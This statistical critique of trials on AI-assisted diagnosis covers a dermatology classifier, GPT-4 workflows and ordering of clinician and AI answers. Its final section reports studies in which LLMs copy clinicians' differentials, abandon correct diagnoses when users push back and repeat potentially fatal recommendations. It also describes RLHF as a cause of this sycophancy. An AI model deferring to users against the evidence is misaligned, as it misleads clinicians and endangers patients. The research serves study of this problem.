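Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, came close to such a test. They randomized whether physicians saw an AI's diagnosis before or after giving their own, and the AI was wrong about a fifth of the time. The results give much less support than the abstract suggests for its claim that physicians who saw the AI's answer first had worse outcomes when it was wrong.

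### Twelve photographs, two rounds

The 153 primary care physicians had six years of practice on average and took part online between June and September 2024. Each viewed 12 photographs of skin conditions, with no information about the patient, and typed up to three diagnoses per photograph. Ten of the photographs showed one of four diseases: atopic dermatitis (eczema), pityriasis rosea (a scaly rash), Lyme disease, or cutaneous T-cell lymphoma (a cancer that appears in the skin). Half the photographs showed dark skin, on which physicians in earlier research had diagnosed these diseases less accurately.

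The diagnoses came from an image classifier that the researchers had trained. It correctly identified 48% of test images, averaged over the four diseases, but the researchers picked photographs so that it would be right on about 9.5 of the 12 that each physician saw. The wrong diagnoses were errors the classifier actually made. Some physicians saw only the predicted disease and the classifier's confidence. Others also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the prediction, similar photographs with the same label, or a short explanation written by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images.

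Everyone answered twice, so that both groups gave each photograph the same number of looks.

| | Human-First | AI-First |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | Physician answers alone | Physician answers with the AI's diagnosis on the screen |
| Round 2 | The AI's diagnosis appears, and the physician answers again | The AI's diagnosis disappears, and the physician answers again |

The four kinds of explanation and two orders divide the physicians into eight groups of about 19 each. Recruitment through online networks may also have led to some careless entries, since the analysis of order includes physicians whose recorded age is under 18.

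### Final accuracy was similar

Without the AI, physicians put the right diagnosis first for 11.5% of the photographs. The AI's help raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Xu and colleagues ran a parallel experiment with 623 laypeople, who only had to decide whether a mole was a melanoma. The physicians had the harder task, according to MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*.

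| Accuracy, Human-First minus AI-First (95% confidence interval) | Physicians | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | −22.6 points (−29.7 to −15.4) | −5.4 points (−7.6 to −3.3) |
| Round 2 | −2.0 points (−9.1 to 5.0) | 0.5 points (−1.7 to 2.6) |

The gap in round 1 shows only that the classifier was more accurate than the people using it. By round 2 the gap had almost closed, and the researchers conclude that the order may not influence final performance. The interval for physicians is too wide to establish this, since Human-First could be nine points worse or five points better. Either difference would be large, because physicians with the AI are right only about a third of the time.

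The comparison in round 2 is also uneven, because the Human-First physicians were looking at the AI's diagnosis when they gave their final answers and the AI-First physicians no longer were. A fairer comparison takes the round in which each group could see it, which is round 2 for Human-First and round 1 for AI-First. The published estimates then put Human-First ahead by 0.2 points, so the disappearing diagnosis does not seem to have distorted the average much. (This comparison has its own flaw, because by then the Human-First physicians had considered each photograph twice.)

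But accuracy over all 12 photographs was unlikely to reveal protection against wrong advice. If writing first preserved 9 right answers for every 100 photographs on which the AI was wrong, overall accuracy would rise by only 1.9 percentage points (9 × 2.5 ÷ 12), because the AI was wrong on 2.5 of the 12 photographs. The trial's margin of error was about seven points in either direction, so the overall result can't show whether writing first protected these physicians well or not at all.

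### What made a physician "deferential"

The case for protection therefore depends on a different measure. Xu and colleagues called physicians deferential if they were right only on images that the AI also got right, so correctly diagnosing even one image that the AI got wrong made a physician non-deferential. Among physicians who read GPT-4V's explanations, the deferential share was 19 percentage points higher in the AI-First group than in the Human-First group.

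The measure does not record whether physicians copied the AI's answer. For example, if a photograph shows eczema and the AI labels it Lyme disease, a physician who answers "psoriasis" did not follow the AI, but that answer counts toward deference just as "Lyme disease" would.

The photographs were so hard for physicians that most physicians would count as deferential even if they never looked at the AI's answer. A physician who is right 11.5% of the time has about a 74% chance (0.885^2.5) of being wrong on all 2.5 of the wrong-advice photographs. If those photographs were harder than the rest, as a classifier's failures often are, that chance would be higher. It would be 88% if physicians were right on only 5% of them.

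By the same arithmetic, a 19-point rise in the deferential share, from 74% to 93%, requires accuracy on the wrong-advice photographs to fall from 11.5% to about 3%. With 2.5 such photographs per physician, that is about one fewer correct answer for every five physicians, or four fewer in a group of 19. Even if order made no difference, two groups of 19 with a true share of 74% would differ by that much about one time in five.

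The definition also makes two other findings harder to interpret. Deferential physicians were 19 points less accurate before they saw the AI, and Xu and colleagues infer that the people who most need help are the easiest to mislead. But sorting physicians by whether they got a hard photograph right will put the more accurate ones in the non-deferential group. Even if all physicians were equally skilled and ignored the AI, those classed as non-deferential would be right on about 18% of the 12 photographs and those classed as deferential on about 9%. Real differences in skill would widen this gap, even if nobody deferred to the AI.

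The researchers also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. After adjustment, the share who were deferential was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13.0). Columbia DBMI presents this as evidence that clinical experience makes physicians resilient to bad advice. It could equally mean that physicians recognize more skin diseases, which would also benefit patients but wouldn't show that experience changes how people treat a machine's suggestion.

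### The abstract's claim and the tests behind it

The abstract's claim about worse outcomes would require comparing accuracy between the two orders on the wrong-advice images alone, but Xu and colleagues do not make that comparison anywhere in the preprint. They compare deferential shares instead, and none of the eight comparisons was statistically significant after they adjusted for differences between participants.

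| Extra deferential share under AI-First, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) | Physicians | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | −0.2 (−17.3 to 16.8) | 9.7 (−1.7 to 21.0) |
| Similar images | 9.0 (−12.5 to 30.5) | 9.8 (−0.7 to 20.3) |
| Heat map | 9.9 (−5.2 to 25.1) | 9.9 (−1.3 to 21.0) |
| GPT-4V's explanation | 12.1 (−4.4 to 28.6) | 7.4 (−3.2 to 17.9) |

(For laypeople who saw only the prediction, the preprint gives one end of the interval as 17.1 in one place and 1.7 in another. Only 1.7 fits the estimate.)

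The 19-point difference for physicians shrinks to 12 points after adjustment, and the interval includes zero. According to the supplementary material, physicians' deference did not differ significantly between the orders. The main text nevertheless describes the findings as "clear evidence" for a Human-First workflow.

The paper also suggests that a language model's explanation, when it comes first, biases physicians more than other kinds of explanation do. The trial's tests do not support this. The effect of order in the GPT-4V group did not differ significantly from that in any other group (p-values from 0.31 to 0.85). Among laypeople, the effect of order was smaller in the GPT-4V group than in the other three groups.

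Still, seven of the eight estimates show more deference under AI-First, so together they can be evidence of an effect even though none is statistically significant on its own. Each row of the table comes from different people, so the estimates can be averaged, with more weight for the more precise ones. The rough average for physicians is 8 extra points of deference under AI-First (95% interval about −1 to 16). For laypeople it is 9 points (about 4 to 15). The preprint therefore has decent evidence that order affects the deferential share among laypeople, and weak evidence that it does so among physicians.

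*Nature Medicine* published the study on August 4, 2026, as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*. All the figures here come from the preprint, and the analysis may have changed before publication. Columbia DBMI's account of the published version repeats the claim about order, quoting Xu as saying that explanations from a language model "produced particularly strong deference" in physicians who saw them first. The account gives no figure or significance test for this effect.

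The direct comparison would be easy to run, because the team has promised its data to researchers for scientific or medical use, but it might not settle much. The 153 physicians gave about 380 final answers on wrong-advice photographs, or about 190 for each order. With accuracy as low as 11.5%, the comparison would reliably detect only differences of about nine percentage points or more. To produce a difference that large, wrong advice would have to eliminate most of the physicians' right answers in one order and almost none in the other.

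### Physicians had few right answers to lose

Xu and colleagues also report that wrong advice barely changed physicians' accuracy, whatever kind of explanation came with it. This finding comes from the Human-First group, because measuring the change required an answer given before the advice. Supporters of writing first could cite it as evidence, since physicians who had already answered showed no measurable loss of accuracy when the AI was wrong.

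However, the physicians probably gave few right answers that wrong advice could have changed. About 76 physicians in the Human-First group saw an average of 2.5 photographs with wrong advice, for a total of about 190. If they were right on 11.5% of these before seeing the advice, they had about 22 right answers to lose, spread over four kinds of explanation. At the 35% rate of harmful switches in the study by Chanda and colleagues, they would have lost about 8 of the 22. That would lower accuracy by four percentage points, which the trial could easily have missed. The physicians may have been resilient to wrong advice, but the photographs were too difficult for the trial to show it.

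The woman with chest pain is a different case, because many GPs would think of a pulmonary embolism unaided once they knew about her swollen calf. A model that suggests a chest infection could therefore turn many correct diagnoses into wrong ones. Protection matters most in cases like hers, where the physician would have made the right diagnosis without the model.

The physicians in this trial also seem to have treated the AI's diagnosis as one possibility among several. With its help, they ranked the right diagnosis first on about 33% of the photographs and listed it among their three diagnoses on about 60%, so they must often have put the AI's right answer second or third. If they did the same with its wrong answers, a wrong suggestion may have done no more than take up one of the three places on their list. Physicians might find it harder to rank an LLM's diagnosis low when it comes with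 a long argument about the patient's history.

### A classifier's label with GPT-4V's reasons

The physicians in the trial received diagnoses from the classifier, not from a language model. The researchers sent each of the classifier's labels, right or wrong, to GPT-4V with the photograph and asked it to explain the reason for that diagnosis. The prompt asked for a few short bullet points, limited to criteria the model was certain of. GPT-4V therefore had no opportunity to disagree with the label, offer an alternative or mention a finding that did not fit. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt may have made the explanations sound more confident.

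Physicians who consult an LLM about a patient usually get a ranked list of diagnoses instead, and they can ask the model about it. This might make a wrong first choice easier to catch. It might also make the error harder to catch, because the model's reasons would draw on the whole history and the physician could spend several minutes reading them. The trial doesn't show which effect is larger.

An image classifier and an LLM may also fail on different cases. According to Xu and colleagues, their AI tended to do better than people when a disease looked subtle and to do poorly when a photograph had atypical or unexpected features. An LLM given a written case can put too much weight on a striking detail or overlook a sentence in the history. A physician who has already written a differential might notice the sentence it missed. The benefit of writing first is less obvious for someone who cannot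 recognize a rash.

### The laypeople give a cleaner result

The measure of deference works much better for the mole task. There were only two possible answers, melanoma or a harmless mole, so anyone who was wrong when the AI was wrong had given the same answer as the AI. Every layperson saw 2 wrong predictions among 12. Laypeople working alone were right 69.7% of the time, and a person with that accuracy who ignored the AI would get both of those images wrong only 9% of the time (0.303²). Deference is much easier to detect against that 9% than against the physicians' 74%, though the 9% would be higher if the AI's errors fell on difficult moles.

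The 9-point difference among laypeople is therefore the study's best evidence that seeing the AI first makes people go along with its errors. It agrees with the X-ray study by Fogliato and colleagues. No group that answered first clearly finished with better overall accuracy in either experiment. For laypeople, this is expected even if the protection is real, because one more correct answer for every 11 people on an image with wrong AI advice raises average accuracy over 12 images by less than one point.

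How far this carries over to physicians is uncertain. A layperson who has just read a short tutorial on melanoma has little basis for defending a first answer, and may defer to the AI whether they answer before or after seeing its suggestion. A physician has more knowledge to help them resist a bad suggestion that comes early, so writing first would help less. But physicians also have less time than volunteers in an experiment, and a hurried physician who sees a plausible answer may never use that knowledge.

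### A trial that would settle the question

Everett and colleagues randomized whether physicians worked through a case before or after consulting the model, but they planted no errors in its suggestions. Qazi and colleagues planted errors but did not randomize the order. A decisive trial would do both, with physicians who could diagnose most of the cases unaided.

| Step | Clinician-first | AI-first | No AI |
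|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the case and writes a differential | Reads the case and the LLM's advice, then writes a differential | Reads the case and writes a differential |
| 2 | Reads the LLM's advice | Still has the advice on the screen | Receives nothing new |
| 3 | Confirms or revises | Confirms or revises | Confirms or revises |

The advice would stay visible until the final answer in both AI groups, unlike in the trial by Xu and colleagues, where its visibility differed between groups. Every physician would answer twice, so that neither order would gain from an extra chance to reconsider. The researchers would generate the advice beforehand and show the same advice in both orders, whatever the physician had written. Comparing the AI groups with the group without AI would show how much wrong advice lowers physicians' accuracy.

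A fourth group could read the case for two minutes before the advice appeared, without writing anything. The meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues suggests this group might do as well as the clinician-first group. If it did, a short delay could replace the rule.

Each physician might diagnose 12 written cases and receive wrong advice on three of them, at unpredictable points. The three cases would vary between physicians, so that every case came with right advice for some and wrong advice for others. The trial could then separate the effect of wrong advice from the difficulty of the case. The LLM should write the wrong advice itself, on instructions to argue for a plausible but mistaken diagnosis, because editing by hand can introduce contradictions. For a patient with a pulmonary embolism, it would argue as convincingly as possible for a chest infection. The trial should also include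 a few errors that a current model made without being instructed to.

The main outcome would be how often physicians put the right diagnosis first in the three wrong-advice cases. The researchers should also count how often physicians adopt the specific diagnosis the model suggested, which the measure of deference could not show. To gauge the potential harm to patients, they should record whether the right diagnosis is still somewhere on the list and whether the physician's next steps would have found it. If a patient has a clot, a GP who writes "chest infection" but orders a test for a clot has made a far less dangerous mistake than one who only prescribes antibiotics.

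The number of physicians depends on how large an effect the trial has to detect. Suppose that with wrong advice, AI-first physicians are right in 50% of cases and clinician-first physicians in 60%. These figures are guesses. The usual formula for comparing two proportions, *p*₁ and *p*₂, gives the number of answers needed in each group:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

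The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% false-alarm rate, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Here *n* is 7.84 × 0.49 ÷ 0.01, or about 384 answers. Three answers from one physician carry less information than three from different physicians. If answers from the same person are correlated at 0.1, the number rises by a fifth to 461, or about 154 physicians per group at three answers each. Xu and colleagues had about that many physicians across all eight of their groups. If the true difference were five points instead of ten, each group would need about 620 physicians.

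The nine cases with right advice also matter, because physicians who write first may reject some good suggestions. If physicians diagnose about 85% of those cases correctly, 154 per group would be enough to detect a drop of about five percentage points. But if the model is accurate, a much smaller drop could cancel the benefit. Suppose the model is wrong in 10 of every 100 cases, and writing first raises accuracy on those 10 by ten points. Physicians would gain one correct diagnosis, and a drop of only 1.1 points on the other 90 cases would cancel that gain. Detecting a drop that small would take more than 3,000 physicians per group. A trial of realistic size could therefore show whether writing first protects physicians from wrong advice, but with an accurate model it could not show whether that protection outweighs the harm from rejecting good advice.

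## Whether the order changes overall accuracy

Everett and colleagues compared the two orders directly, using an LLM and physicians who could solve most of the cases unaided. They scored whole answers instead of singling out cases where the model was wrong. Physicians who consulted the model first averaged 85%, and those who wrote their own diagnosis first averaged 82%. This gap could easily be due to chance, but the trial was too small to rule out a considerably larger one.

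### Two ways of working with the same GPT-4

Of the 70 physicians, 39 were residents still in training and 31 were fully trained attendings. All but two worked in internal medicine. They joined one-hour remote sessions in groups of up to five, and a researcher showed them how to paste a case into the model. They then worked in random order through the six written cases from the trial by Goh and colleagues, completing as many as they could, but were told to put quality before quantity. They filled in the same grid as in that trial. Graders who did not know which group an answer came from scored it out of 19.

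In the clinician-first workflow, the physician read the case and completed the grid using ordinary sources such as UpToDate, PubMed and Google, then pasted the case and the answers into GPT-4. The model had instructions to analyze the case independently before considering the physician's answers, but those answers seem to have influenced it anyway. It returned its own diagnoses and next steps, followed immediately by the synthesis, the table that compares the two opinions and critiques each diagnosis. The physician could discuss the case with the model, and then had to revise or confirm the original answers.

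In the AI-first workflow, the physician pasted the case into the model at the start and could use the model to generate ideas, interpret findings and draft answers. The model gave its diagnoses and next steps before the physician had offered any. The synthesis afterwards was optional. The AI-first physicians completed the grid once, while the clinician-first physicians produced two sets of answers. Their first set served as the baseline for conventional resources.

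| | Average score | Gain over conventional resources, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional resources | 75% | – |
| Clinician-first | 82% | 6.8 (4.0 to 9.6) |
| AI-first | 85% | 9.9 (4.7 to 15) |

Both workflows helped mainly by making very low scores less common. After adjustment for differences between cases and physicians, physicians scored 3.0 points higher with the AI-first workflow than with the clinician-first workflow (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6).

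### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "equal"

The difference is not statistically significant, but the confidence interval includes an AI-first advantage of 7 points, which is as large as the gain clinician-first physicians got from the model.

To show that two workflows are equally good, researchers choose the largest difference they would consider unimportant and check that the whole interval falls within that limit. If the limit were 3 points, the interval would have to lie between −3 and 3. The lower end of this trial's interval is above −3, but the upper end is far above 3. The trial is therefore reasonable evidence that AI-first is not much worse than clinician-first on cases like these, but it leaves open whether AI-first is clearly better.

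The trial would probably have missed a real difference of 3 points. Everett and colleagues planned it to detect a difference of 10 points and acknowledge its limited precision for smaller ones. The interval's width implies a standard error of about 2.4 points ((7.6 + 1.7) ÷ (2 × 1.96)). With that precision, a true difference of 3 points would reach statistical significance only about one time in four. Raising the chance to 80% would take about five times as many physicians, or roughly 350.

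The dermatology trial by Xu and colleagues also found no clear difference in final accuracy, but its interval for physicians was even wider. Neither trial justifies telling a hospital that the order makes no difference.

### The final diagnosis and next steps

The two groups differed most on the final diagnosis and next steps, which Everett and colleagues call clinically actionable decisions. These decisions are worth 4 of the 19 points, and AI-first physicians scored 8.9 percentage points higher on them (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). The groups differed by only 0.4 points on the part of the grid covering evidence for and against each diagnosis.

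On a four-point scale, 8.9% is 0.36 of a point, so AI-first physicians earned about one extra point in every three cases. They could have earned it by giving the best diagnosis instead of a plausible one, or by choosing good next steps instead of mediocre ones. The published results don't separate points for diagnosis from points for next steps, so they don't show whether AI-first physicians made correct diagnoses more often.

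After the clinician-first physicians consulted the model, 52 of their scores rose, by 102 points in total, and 12 fell, by 13 points. The net gain was about 0.6 of a point per case on the same four-point scale. Perfect scores increased from 61 to 88. The group gained 14.9 percentage points over its own first answers, and the AI-first group finished another 8.9 points ahead. Physicians who wrote first therefore got a little over 60% of the improvement that the AI-first group seems to have had.

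We would expect this result if physicians hold on to answers they have already written, or if the model gave less useful advice after reading the physician's answer. The trial's data don't show which explanation is correct. We also can't compare how often each order led to harmful changes, because the AI-first physicians recorded no earlier answers. The physicians may not have noticed the harm. In both groups, about 96% said the model's recommendations had made them more confident in their differential, even though 8% of the clinician-first scores on these decisions went down.

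The 8.9-point result is also less secure than its confidence interval suggests. This score is not among the five secondary outcomes listed in the trial's registration, Stanford University's *Diagnostic Reasoning With Customized GPT-4 Model*. According to Syfrah (2025), a website that republishes registry entries, the researchers first submitted the registration on February 11, 2025, 18 days after the last participant had finished. The paper dates the registration from December 16, 2024, when enrollment began. The total score was an obvious main outcome because Goh and colleagues had used it before, but the score for these four points is one of several parts of the grid that the researchers could have singled out after seeing the results.

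Everett and colleagues tested this difference with a simple t-test, although they analyzed the total score with a model that accounted for physicians answering several cases each. The t-test treats the 254 cases as if each came from a different physician. If one physician's scores on different cases are correlated at 0.1, the interval widens to roughly 0 to 18. At 0.15, the highest correlation that Goh and colleagues allowed for when planning their trial, it just includes zero. Adjusting for case difficulty might narrow it again, so the result is best treated as borderline.

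### Time, and the physicians who skipped steps

AI-first physicians spent an average of 631 seconds on each case and clinician-first physicians spent 688, a difference that was not statistically significant. AI-first physicians completed an average of 4.0 cases in the session, compared with 3.4 for clinician-first physicians.

Six of the 43 clinician-first physicians did not follow the procedure in every case. For example, some pasted in the case without their own answers, and some did not start a new chat for each case. The main analysis kept these six in their assigned group, which preserves the benefit of randomization. When the researchers excluded them, the clinician-first average rose to 723 seconds, and the 92-second difference became statistically significant.

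That second comparison probably overstates how much time writing first adds. If the six completed an average number of cases, they spent only about 470 seconds on each, so leaving them out removes some of the fastest people from one group but not from the other. The 57-second figure probably understates the added time, because it includes physicians who saved time by skipping part of the procedure. The true increase for these cases is probably between 60 and 90 seconds.

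Other research does little to narrow this down. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled three studies of how long clinicians took and found an average difference of 0.4 minutes, with an interval from about four minutes faster to five minutes slower.

### Sessions, baselines and a model that was usually right

The researchers randomized whole sessions instead of individual physicians, so everyone in a session used the same workflow. Each session had at most five people, so the 27 AI-first physicians were spread over at least six sessions and the 43 clinician-first physicians over at least nine. Physicians in the same session may resemble each other, for instance because they work at the same hospital. The analysis allowed for differences between physicians but not between sessions, so the interval of −1.7 to 7.6 is probably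 somewhat too narrow.

The groups also differed in ways that could have affected the scores. Physicians from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center made up 56% of the AI-first group but 35% of the clinician-first group. Generative AI was used more than once a month by 59% of the AI-first group and 72% of the clinician-first group. If experience with such tools helps, the difference in AI use favored the clinician-first group, and the advantage of AI-first may be larger than 3 points.

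The comparison with conventional resources has a different weakness, because nobody in the trial worked without AI throughout. The clinician-first physicians gave their baseline answers and then reviewed each case with the model's help, and some of them might have improved on a second look without it. The gain in the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues has the same problem. Physicians who know that help is coming may also put less effort into a first answer, but there is little sign of this here, since physicians without GPT-4 had a median score of 74% on the same cases in the earlier trial. Neither problem affects the comparison between the two orders as directly, although the second look could have helped the clinician-first group there too.

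A more important limit on that comparison is that the researchers planted no errors and GPT-4 scored much higher than unaided physicians. As with the invented model A, these conditions favor AI-first even if that order produces more harmful switches. Writing first could therefore protect physicians from the model's errors even if AI-first did slightly better in this trial, and a model that was wrong more often could reverse the result.

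It is less clear how far GPT-4 was ahead of the physicians it assisted. The paper gives the model's score when working alone as 87% in the results, a median of 89.5% in the discussion and 90% in the abstract. Probably 87% is the average and 90% is the rounded median. If so, the abstract lists the model's median alongside the physicians' averages, and the model's average was 2 points above that of AI-first physicians and 5 points above that of clinician-first physicians.

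The model's scores come from only 30 answers, five for each case. The graders counted only the first three of its seven next steps, but the model had not been told to rank them, so its best suggestions may have gone unscored. Everett and colleagues report no significant difference between assisted physicians and AI alone. With so few answers, this is no better evidence that the two are equally accurate than the comparison between the orders is that the orders are equal. Still, the gap between assisted physicians and AI alone looks much smaller than in the trial by Goh and colleagues.

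*Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) studied both orders using PULSE, a medical LLM that searches the scientific literature. The 82 cases were difficult endocrine disorders, some extremely rare. PULSE ranked the right diagnosis first in 57% of cases, compared with 35% for junior specialists working alone, so a test of order with a less accurate model would be useful.

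Five junior specialists gave their own diagnoses and then reviewed PULSE's. They corrected 35% to 47% of their initial errors, depending on the person, and sometimes adopted a wrong suggestion. But comparing two orders is difficult with so few physicians, because their ability varies too much. Working alone, one ranked the right diagnosis first in 46% of cases and another in only 15%.

### Why these physicians gained when those in 2023 did not

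In the 2023 trial by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 improved scores on the same cases by only 2 points. Everett and colleagues attribute the larger gains in their trial to the customized system. They argue that the underlying model had not improved on these cases, since GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% in the first trial and 89.5% in the second.

The results of the two trials may not conflict. The interval around the earlier trial's 2-point gain extends to 8 points, so it includes the clinician-first physicians' gain of 6.8 points. By a rough calculation from the published intervals, the clinician-first gain was 4.8 points larger than the gain in the earlier trial (95% interval about −2 to 11), and the AI-first gain was 7.9 points larger (about 0 to 16). So the AI-first physicians probably benefited more than those in the earlier trial, but the clinician-first physicians may not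 have.

If the improvement is real, the synthesis is unlikely to be the main cause. Clinician-first physicians were meant to see it in every case and AI-first physicians saw it only if they chose to, yet the AI-first group improved at least as much. The synthesis could still have been more useful to physicians who had written an answer for the model to criticize, but establishing that would require a trial that gave it to only some of them.

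The custom prompt and the procedure around it are more plausible explanations. Every physician watched a demonstration, was told to paste in the whole case and normally received a full differential with next steps. Some physicians in the earlier trial may never have asked for that much. A good prompt could help physicians just by making sure they saw what GPT-4 could already do, even if it didn't make the model more capable.

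The physicians in the later trial were also more familiar with LLMs. Everett and colleagues report that 8% of theirs were first-time users of generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial. In the earlier trial's own table, 16% had never used the LLM and another 12% had used it once, a total of 28%. Of the physicians who received GPT-4 in the earlier trial, 36% had been using it more than once a month, while 67% of those in the later trial used generative AI that often.

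In the earlier trial, physicians who used AI more than once a month gained 5 points, while the rest lost half a point. Applying these results to each trial's mix of users gives an expected gain of about 1.5 points in the earlier trial and 3.2 in the later one, so familiarity would account for less than 2 points of the improvement. These subgroup estimates are very imprecise, but the later trial also suggests that familiarity was not decisive, since its AI-first physicians had less experience with AI than the other group and still scored higher.

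Physicians in the later trial may also have worked more slowly. They completed 3.4 to 4.0 cases each, while those with GPT-4 in the earlier trial completed 5.0 in a session of the same length. The earlier group spent a median of 519 seconds on a case, compared with averages of 631 and 688 in the later trial. These comparisons are approximate, because medians for time are usually lower than averages and the demonstration and surveys took up part of the later sessions. Still, some of the gain could come from physicians spending longer on each case, for whatever reason.

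The preprint, *From Tool to Teammate*, concluded that a customized GPT can meaningfully improve diagnostic accuracy. The published version is more cautious. It keeps that conclusion for written cases but describes the whole trial as exploratory and its effects as hypothesis-generating.

Researchers could find out what helped by randomly assigning physicians to ordinary GPT-4 with the case already pasted in, the customized version without the synthesis, or the customized version with it. The answer could matter more to a hospital than the order of work, because physicians scored 7 to 10 points above the conventional baseline with either order, and the estimated difference between the orders was only 3 points. If most of the gain over the baseline came from making sure the model received the whole case and returned a complete differential, a hospital could get it with either order.

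## Whether the clinician's answer biases the model

A physician who writes a differential before consulting an LLM may paste it in with the case. If the model then repeats that differential, the physician may mistake the repetition for an independent second opinion. This could not happen in the dermatology trial by Xu and colleagues, because the image classifier received only a photograph and the physician's first answer could not affect it.

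### Fifty-eight encounters from one trial

In the trial by Everett and colleagues, only physicians in the clinician-first group gave GPT-4 their answers. GPT-4 had instructions to analyze the case before considering those answers, but the researcher who ran the sessions saw signs in the transcripts that it was not doing so, and the team checked for this after the trial.

The researchers randomly drew 29 encounters from each group, 14 on one case and 15 on another. They used GPT-4o to check whether each diagnosis and next step a clinician-first physician wrote, or an equivalent phrase, appeared in the model's "independent" analysis. AI-first physicians had recorded nothing before seeing the model's list, so the researchers also compared the model's lists from the AI-first group with the clinician-first physicians' answers.

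| Everything the physician wrote was in the model's analysis | Model received case and answers | Model received case only |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses | 48% | 3% |
| Next steps | 52% | 24% |

All three of the model's diagnoses matched the clinician's in 14 encounters when the model was given the clinician's answers and in 1 when it was given only the case, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Differences between the two groups of physicians cannot explain the gap either, because both counts use answers from the clinician-first group. But requiring all three diagnoses to match makes the effect look larger than it is for any single diagnosis. If each diagnosis had the same, independent chance of matching, that chance would be about 33% when the model was given only the case and 78% when it was also given the answers.

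Some of the gap may come from wording. A model that has read "PE" in the physician's answer will probably write "PE" or "pulmonary embolism", which GPT-4o can easily match. Without that cue, it might write "venous thromboembolism", which GPT-4o might not count as a match. The sample also covers only two of the trial's six cases. But some clinician-first physicians forgot to paste in their answers, and any such encounters in the sample would make the effect look too small.

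A follow-up by some of the same researchers makes copying the most likely explanation. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-4o on data from the trial, with and without the clinicians' reasoning. When the reasoning was included, the share of runs in which at least three of the model's diagnoses matched the clinician's rose from 8% to 79%.

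Overlap alone does no harm if the physician was right, and this analysis did not measure whether copying made the model's advice less useful.

### Why a model agrees with its user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user, whether or not the user is right. Everett and colleagues link it to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and pick the one they prefer. Developers train a second program, called a preference model, to predict these choices, and then adjust the LLM to produce answers that the preference model scores highly. If people pick agreeable answers slightly more often than accuracy justifies, the preference model rewards agreement and the LLM learns to agree. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which preference models rewarded sycophancy.

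A model can also copy a physician's diagnoses without any tendency to please the user, because it generates each word from all the text it is given. Those diagnoses can influence the model's own list even if it is instructed to ignore them. The order of the findings can have a similar effect. *CLIMB* (2026) reports that in simulated consultations about patients with two diseases, GPT-5.6 identified the disease whose findings came first about twice as often as the other.

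Lopez and colleagues use the term "content steering" for cases where a model's answer includes more of a clinician's diagnoses or next steps than it would have without seeing them, whatever the cause. Some steering is reasonable, because a physician's diagnosis may reflect something missing from the written case, such as how ill the patient looks. But the physician cannot tell whether the model reached a diagnosis on its own.

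### What happens when the clinician is wrong

Lopez and colleagues tested whether a clinician's wrong answer biases the model, using 61 difficult NEJM cases and eight models. Some models were run at several settings for how much they reason before answering, which made 21 versions in total. Each version diagnosed every case 20 times from the case alone, and again after reading a clinician's misleading differential that lacked the right diagnosis. After reading it, the models listed the right diagnosis less often, by 5.4 percentage points on average. The drop was statistically significant in 14 of the 21 versions.

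In a separate test, after the model had chosen a diagnosis, a clinician argued with it in favor of either the right diagnosis or a plausible wrong one.

| Model | Right diagnosis on its list, after a misleading differential | Gave up a right diagnosis when the clinician argued for a wrong one | Accepted the right diagnosis when the clinician argued for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −29.8 points | 97% | 100% |
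| GPT-5, no extra reasoning | −10.4 points | 46% | 86% |
| GPT-5, with extra reasoning | −1.7 to −4.4 points | 6% to 7% | 26% to 28% |

The problem is much smaller in some newer models than in GPT-4o. Gemini 3 Pro's lists hardly changed after a misleading differential, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost between 1.6 and 4.9 points. Extra reasoning made GPT-5 harder to mislead but also harder to correct, which suggests that it made the model less likely to change its answers in general rather than better at judging arguments.

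Models lost an average of 5.4 points when the clinician's differential was misleading and gained an average of 20.4 points when it was an expert's. The expert's list always contained the right diagnosis, so a model could gain simply by copying it, and a physician learns nothing from seeing their own correct diagnosis again. The loss matters more than its size suggests because the misleading differentials resemble the cases in which a physician most needs help, when the right diagnosis has not occurred to them.

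The invented model A was right in 20 of the 30 cases that the clinician missed, and the clinician-first workflow got 81 of 100 cases right. If reading the clinician's answer made the model 30 percentage points less accurate on those 30 cases, as with GPT-4o, it would be right in only 11 of them, and the workflow's total would fall to about 76. The model might also copy some of the clinician's right answers in cases where it would otherwise have misled the clinician, but that could save only one case. If the loss were only 3 points, as with GPT-5 using extra reasoning, the total would barely change.

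Models also repeated dangerous advice. Other physicians had rated how much harm the misleading clinicians' recommended next steps could cause. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the potentially fatal recommendations at least once in 20 runs, compared with 11% for Gemini 3 Pro at its highest reasoning setting.

### Reasons, rank and patients' beliefs

A bare diagnosis may influence a model less than one with reasons attached. In *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, Qwen3.7-plus and Claude Sonnet 5 308 multiple-choice cases. When a clinician's stated answer differed from the model's, the model switched to it 2% to 14% of the time. The rate was lowest for medical students and generally higher for senior clinicians. But when the clinician told the model it was wrong and gave plausible, made-up reasons, the model changed about 30% of its right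 answers to the clinician's wrong one.

In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the grid included findings for and against each diagnosis, so physicians who pasted in the whole grid also gave the model their reasons. But reasons do not always make a model more likely to go along with the clinician. Lopez and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned a correct diagnosis 43% of the time when the clinician gave reasons and 74% of the time when the clinician did not.

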